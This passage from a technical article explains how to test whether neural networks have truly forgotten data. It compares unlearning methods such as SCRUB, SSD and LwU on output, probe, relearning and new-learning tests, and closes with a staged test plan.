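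Network C's result gives little evidence about whether the forgotten list is still stored, because dormant units or badly scaled weights could slow down all learning either way. Training C on a few unrelated tasks would confirm the damage. Testers could then try to repair the damage without giving C any information about the list, for instance by rescaling the weights, and run both tests again. If C now needed 20 steps for the forgotten list and 100 for the control, the list had still been stored and the damage had been slowing its relearning.

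Network D learns new lists at a normal speed, so general damage can't explain why it takes 500 steps to relearn the forgotten list. A network that had never seen the list would need only about 100, so D also differs from a retrained reference. The forgetting method may have pushed the probabilities of the correct answers far below chance, which relearning must first undo. Testers can check this by comparing those probabilities with the reference's. They should also try relearning with other optimizers and reworded versions of the list, because if one of these brings the list back in 20 steps, D had kept it.

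### Seven methods compared on the same networks

Yong and colleagues applied several kinds of test to the same image classifiers. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, used seven methods to make it forget the aeroplane class, and retrained ten networks without that class to serve as a reference. They kept an eleventh retrained network out of the reference group to show what a successful result should look like.

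Boundary Shrink moves the boundaries between classes, UNSIR impairs the network with noise and then repairs it, and Amnesiac trains the network on altered labels. POUR-P and POUR-D are two versions of a method that works on the network's representations. CKA is the network's average similarity to the ten retrained networks, measured in the last layer before the output. The probe is a new linear output layer trained on all ten classes.

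| Network | Accuracy, forgotten class | Accuracy, other classes | Membership inference | CKA, forgotten class | CKA, other classes | Probe, forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 81.1% | 0.580 | 0.916 | 98.2% |
| Retrained | 0% | 98.7% | 26.3% | 0.800 | 0.926 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 40.2% | 0.517 | 0.819 | 46.0% |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6% | 84.3% | 22.1% | 0.443 | 0.750 | 49.4% |
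| UNSIR | 0% | 27.6% | 20.1% | 0.017 | 0.044 | 54.2% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 4.2% | 0.087 | 0.786 | 74.7% |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 4.9% | 0.603 | 0.897 | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 98.4% | 10.8% | 0.627 | 0.915 | 83.4% |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 96.9% | 11.0% | 0.630 | 0.891 | 70.2% |

Five of the seven methods succeeded, judged by the two accuracy columns. The target for the membership inference score is the retrained network's 26.3%, so Amnesiac and SSD, at 4% to 5%, are well below it, which makes the treated networks look unusual. Yong and colleagues instead treat a lower score as better, which would rank these two methods first.

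The CKA scores for the forgotten class lead to a different conclusion. The original network scored 0.580 before any forgetting, so SCRUB moved the network away from the retrained ones and SSD brought it only slightly closer. To see whether such gaps could be due to chance, Yong and colleagues compared the retrained networks with one another and got scores from 0.777 to 0.836. The held-back network's score fell inside that range, while the scores of all seven treated networks fell outside it.

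A result outside the range shows that a network differs from retrained ones, but the difference can have opposite causes. UNSIR's network had lost most of its information about the other classes, and even with a new output layer it classified only 24% of their images correctly. POUR-P's network resembled the retrained networks more than most, with one of the highest CKA scores, but it also kept the most readable information about aeroplanes, with a probe score 38 points above the reference.

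For the relearning test, they fine-tuned four of the treated networks and the ten retrained ones on only five pictures of aeroplanes. They counted how many epochs each network took to recognise at least 90% of new aeroplane pictures.

| Network | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
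| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SCRUB's fast recovery is weak evidence that it suppressed information about aeroplanes rather than removing it. Its network recovered about ten times as fast as the retrained networks, but it no longer classified anything else correctly. Training on only five aeroplane pictures rewards a network for labelling every picture "aeroplane", which gets all the aeroplanes right. The probe also found no more information in SCRUB's network than in the reference. A better recovery target would require good accuracy on both the forgotten class and the others.

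The case against SSD is stronger. Its networks recovered sooner than the retrained ones and kept far more of their accuracy on the other classes, and their probe score was 25 points above the reference. POUR-D gave a similar result, although one of its three runs never recovered.

The probe detected information in Amnesiac's networks that the other two tests missed, scoring 74.7% against 45.1% for the reference. These networks never recovered within the relearning budget, so a tester who ran only the output and relearning tests would probably have concluded that the information was gone. The difference may be partly due to the amount of data, because the probe learned from the full dataset and the relearning test used five pictures. But seven of the ten retrained networks succeeded with the same five. Amnesiac's networks were either slow to learn anything, like network C, or slow to learn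 about aeroplanes in particular, like network D.

The study doesn't show which, because Yong and colleagues did not train any of the networks on a new task. Training each network on five pictures of a class none of them had seen would have given a first answer. This control would also strengthen the result for SSD, since its networks might learn any class from five pictures more easily than the retrained ones do.

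The combination of results also depends on the network and the data, so testers can't assume that a method's results in one setting will hold in another. On CIFAR-100 with a larger ResNet-50, SCRUB left accuracy on the forgotten class at 67.8%, so it failed the simplest test there.

### Learning and forgetting in one system

Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, evaluated one system, LwU, on both learning a series of tasks and deleting data. LwU estimates how much each weight matters for the retained data and for the forget set. It freezes weights that matter only for the retained data. It gives new random values to weights that matter only for the forget set and makes them available for later tasks. If a weight matters for both, LwU applies gradient ascent but leaves out the part of each step that would affect the retained data. The remaining weights learn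 the next task.

To score learning, they measure plasticity P and stability S. P is the average over new tasks of

(accuracy after learning − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

and S is 1 minus the average accuracy that earlier tasks later lost. They combine the two as

Score = 2PS / (P + S)

Some of the systems that Vahedifar and colleagues compared lost no accuracy on earlier tasks when the tester told the network which task each picture came from. These systems make the weights used for old tasks unreachable, and the researchers explain that nothing was forgotten "because nothing was allowed to move." When the tester withheld this information, one of these systems, NISPA, lost an average of 79 points on earlier CIFAR-100 tasks, while another, SNV, lost only 24. LwU lost 52.

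For deletion, they compared each method with a retrained network and awarded medals to the methods with the closest results. LwU came first on CIFAR-10. The next table shows some results for a small image classifier. A subclass is a group of images within a class whose label stays in use, and U-LiRA is the membership test that judges each example separately.

| Test | Retrained | LwU | Bad Teacher |
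|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after deleting a whole class | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Accuracy after deleting a subclass | 25.4% | 85.6% | 30.0% |
| U-LiRA AUC after deleting single images | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.89 |

The original network recognised 94.6% of the subclass, so LwU had barely reduced recognition. Bad Teacher came close to the reference on the subclass, but an attacker could easily identify individual images it was meant to forget. Neither method would be acceptable for both kinds of request, and the medal ranking doesn't show this. Vahedifar and colleagues acknowledge LwU's weakness on subclasses. They explain that a subclass shares almost all of its important weights with the rest of its class, so LwU finds few weights it can safely clear.

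Learning scores need a reference too. Javidnia (2026), in *Functional compatibility as a determinant of persistent neural learning*, compares a network that must preserve certain behaviour with the same network, starting from identical weights, without that requirement. His measure of compatibility is

κ = ‖Πg‖² / ‖g‖²

where g is the gradient for the new material over the weights that may change, and Πg is the part of it that leaves the protected behaviour alone. If g = (3, 4) and only the second direction is safe, κ = 16/25 = 0.64. Under certain conditions on the loss and the step size, he proves that

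loss reduction with protection / loss reduction without it ≥ λκ/3

where λ is the share of the safe step that the network actually takes. With λ = 1, the protected network achieves at least 21% of the unrestricted improvement in this example. In his experiments, raising κ while holding the unrestricted improvement constant increased the amount of lasting learning, in image and text models alike.

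The comparison distinguishes a reduction in learning caused by protecting old knowledge from a general inability to learn, but only if the tester reports both loss reductions. A network with almost no plasticity might reduce its loss by 0.009 with protection and 0.010 without it. The ratio of 0.9 looks excellent, although the network learns almost nothing either way.

Javidnia also counts only changes to the ordinary weights as lasting learning. His system adds a separate correction that makes its outputs on the current examples exactly match the unrestricted network's. An output test on those examples would show complete learning even if only part of that learning were stored in the weights.

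### Why an average hides failures

Suppose a tester converts the answers to the three questions into scores from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, and averages them. These numbers are also invented:

| Network | Forgotten answers absent from outputs | Resistance to recovery | Ability to learn new tasks | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Damaged | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
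| Mediocre | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The average doesn't distinguish a network that still holds everything from one that can hardly learn. A harmonic mean distinguishes both from the mediocre network but not from each other. The score used by Vahedifar and colleagues has the same limitation. A network that half-learns every task and forgets nothing (P = 0.5, S = 1) gets 0.67, and so does a network that learns every task fully and later loses half of each.

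The scores are also not independent. Damage lowers the network's ability to learn, but it usually also makes recovery harder, so a better recovery score partly offsets the lower learning score. Even a full reset could score well on all three questions, so any comparison has to include retained accuracy.

*Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Pareto analysis for methods that edit or remove knowledge. One method counts as better than another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The paper's measures are suppression of the target, preservation of neighbouring knowledge and stable performance on later tasks. The same rule works for the three questions here. It often leaves several methods unranked, and the choice between them depends on the purpose. Testers can also run each method at several strengths and plot the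 results, because a single setting may make a method look better or worse than it is.

### A test plan in order of cost

A single clear failure can settle the matter, so it makes sense to start with the cheapest test:

| Step | What to run | Controls and references |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outputs | Varied questions with many samples each, accuracy on retained data, membership inference | Original model and retrained reference on the same questions; unseen examples for membership inference |
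| 2. Rounding | Step 1 again after rounding the weights to 4 bits | The reference, rounded in the same way |
| 3. Representations | Linear probes on several layers | The reference, probed with the same data and settings |
| 4. Relearning | Separate runs on the forgotten material and on matched control material, then a test with some forgotten facts held out | The reference on both sets, with the learning rate tuned for every run |
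| 5. New learning | Several tasks unrelated to the forget set | The original model and a fresh network |

If step 1 shows a clear leak, developers can stop and change the method. A clean result only justifies going on to the next step. The amount of computation starts to grow at step 4, which takes 18 training runs for each network (two sets of material, three learning rates and three seeds).

The control runs in step 4 also give an early warning of lost plasticity. If the treated network learns the control material much more slowly than the reference does, slow relearning of the forget set is not evidence of removal. Testers should move to step 5 before drawing any conclusion about the forgotten material. Because the control material resembles the forget set, normal speed on it doesn't guarantee normal speed on other kinds of task.

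Training reference networks can take more compute than all five steps together, but testers need to do it only once for a given forget set. Yong and colleagues retrained ten networks in just under one hour on a single A100 graphics processor and used them to evaluate all seven methods. Developers of a large language model can usually repeat only the fine-tuning, which doesn't help when the data to be forgotten came from pretraining. Matched control material matters most in that case, because it lets testers use the treated network as its own comparison.

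### How the purpose decides which answer matters

The same four networks would get different verdicts from developers with different aims:

| Network (steps for forgotten and control lists) | Deleting private data | Keeping dangerous knowledge out of released weights | Making room for new learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (20, 100) | Fails | Fails | Acceptable |
| B (100, 100) | Best result | Possibly removed, but easy to teach again | Acceptable |
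| C (500, 500) | Unclear | Harder to misuse, but also harder to adapt | Fails |
| D (500, 100) | Suspect, because it differs from the reference | Best result, if other procedures are also slow | Acceptable |

When the aim is to delete private data, the treated network should be as close as possible to a reference network that never had the data. More resistance than the reference network shows is a warning sign. Yong and colleagues accept that output tests may be enough if an attacker can see only the outputs. Auditors and anyone who downloads the weights can look inside the network, so the other tests are also needed in those cases.

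Privacy tests should also use more than one attack. Vahedifar and colleagues deleted single images from a CIFAR-100 classifier. With SalUn, accuracy understated the exposure of those images. It was 74.8%, close to the retrained network's 69.5%, but U-LiRA reached an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.82 for the original network, so by this measure SalUn had made the images easier to identify. With LwU, U-LiRA understated the exposure. It reached an AUC of only 0.55, but accuracy on the deleted images was 95.6%, and guessing that an image was in the training data whenever the network classifies it correctly would give an AUC of 0.63 against the retrained network.

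For dangerous knowledge in released weights, the most important measure is how much work the easiest successful recovery takes. Whether the network resembles a retrained one matters less. Network B may have lost the knowledge completely, but anyone with suitable data can teach it that knowledge again in 100 steps. Network D is better for this purpose if it also resists other ways of relearning. The test of new learning then shows whether ordinary users can still adapt the model.

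If developers want to make room for new learning, they should first measure how well the network learns new tasks. It may not matter that old information is recoverable if it doesn't interfere with that learning. Vahedifar and colleagues argue that clearing weights after a deletion gives the network more capacity for later tasks. But in their experiments, only 0.06% of the weights mattered mainly for the forget set, and about 90% were still free after the last task, so clearing added almost nothing to the capacity already available. A better test would fill the network with tasks until it learns new ones poorly, then compare how well it learns the next task with and without the clearing.
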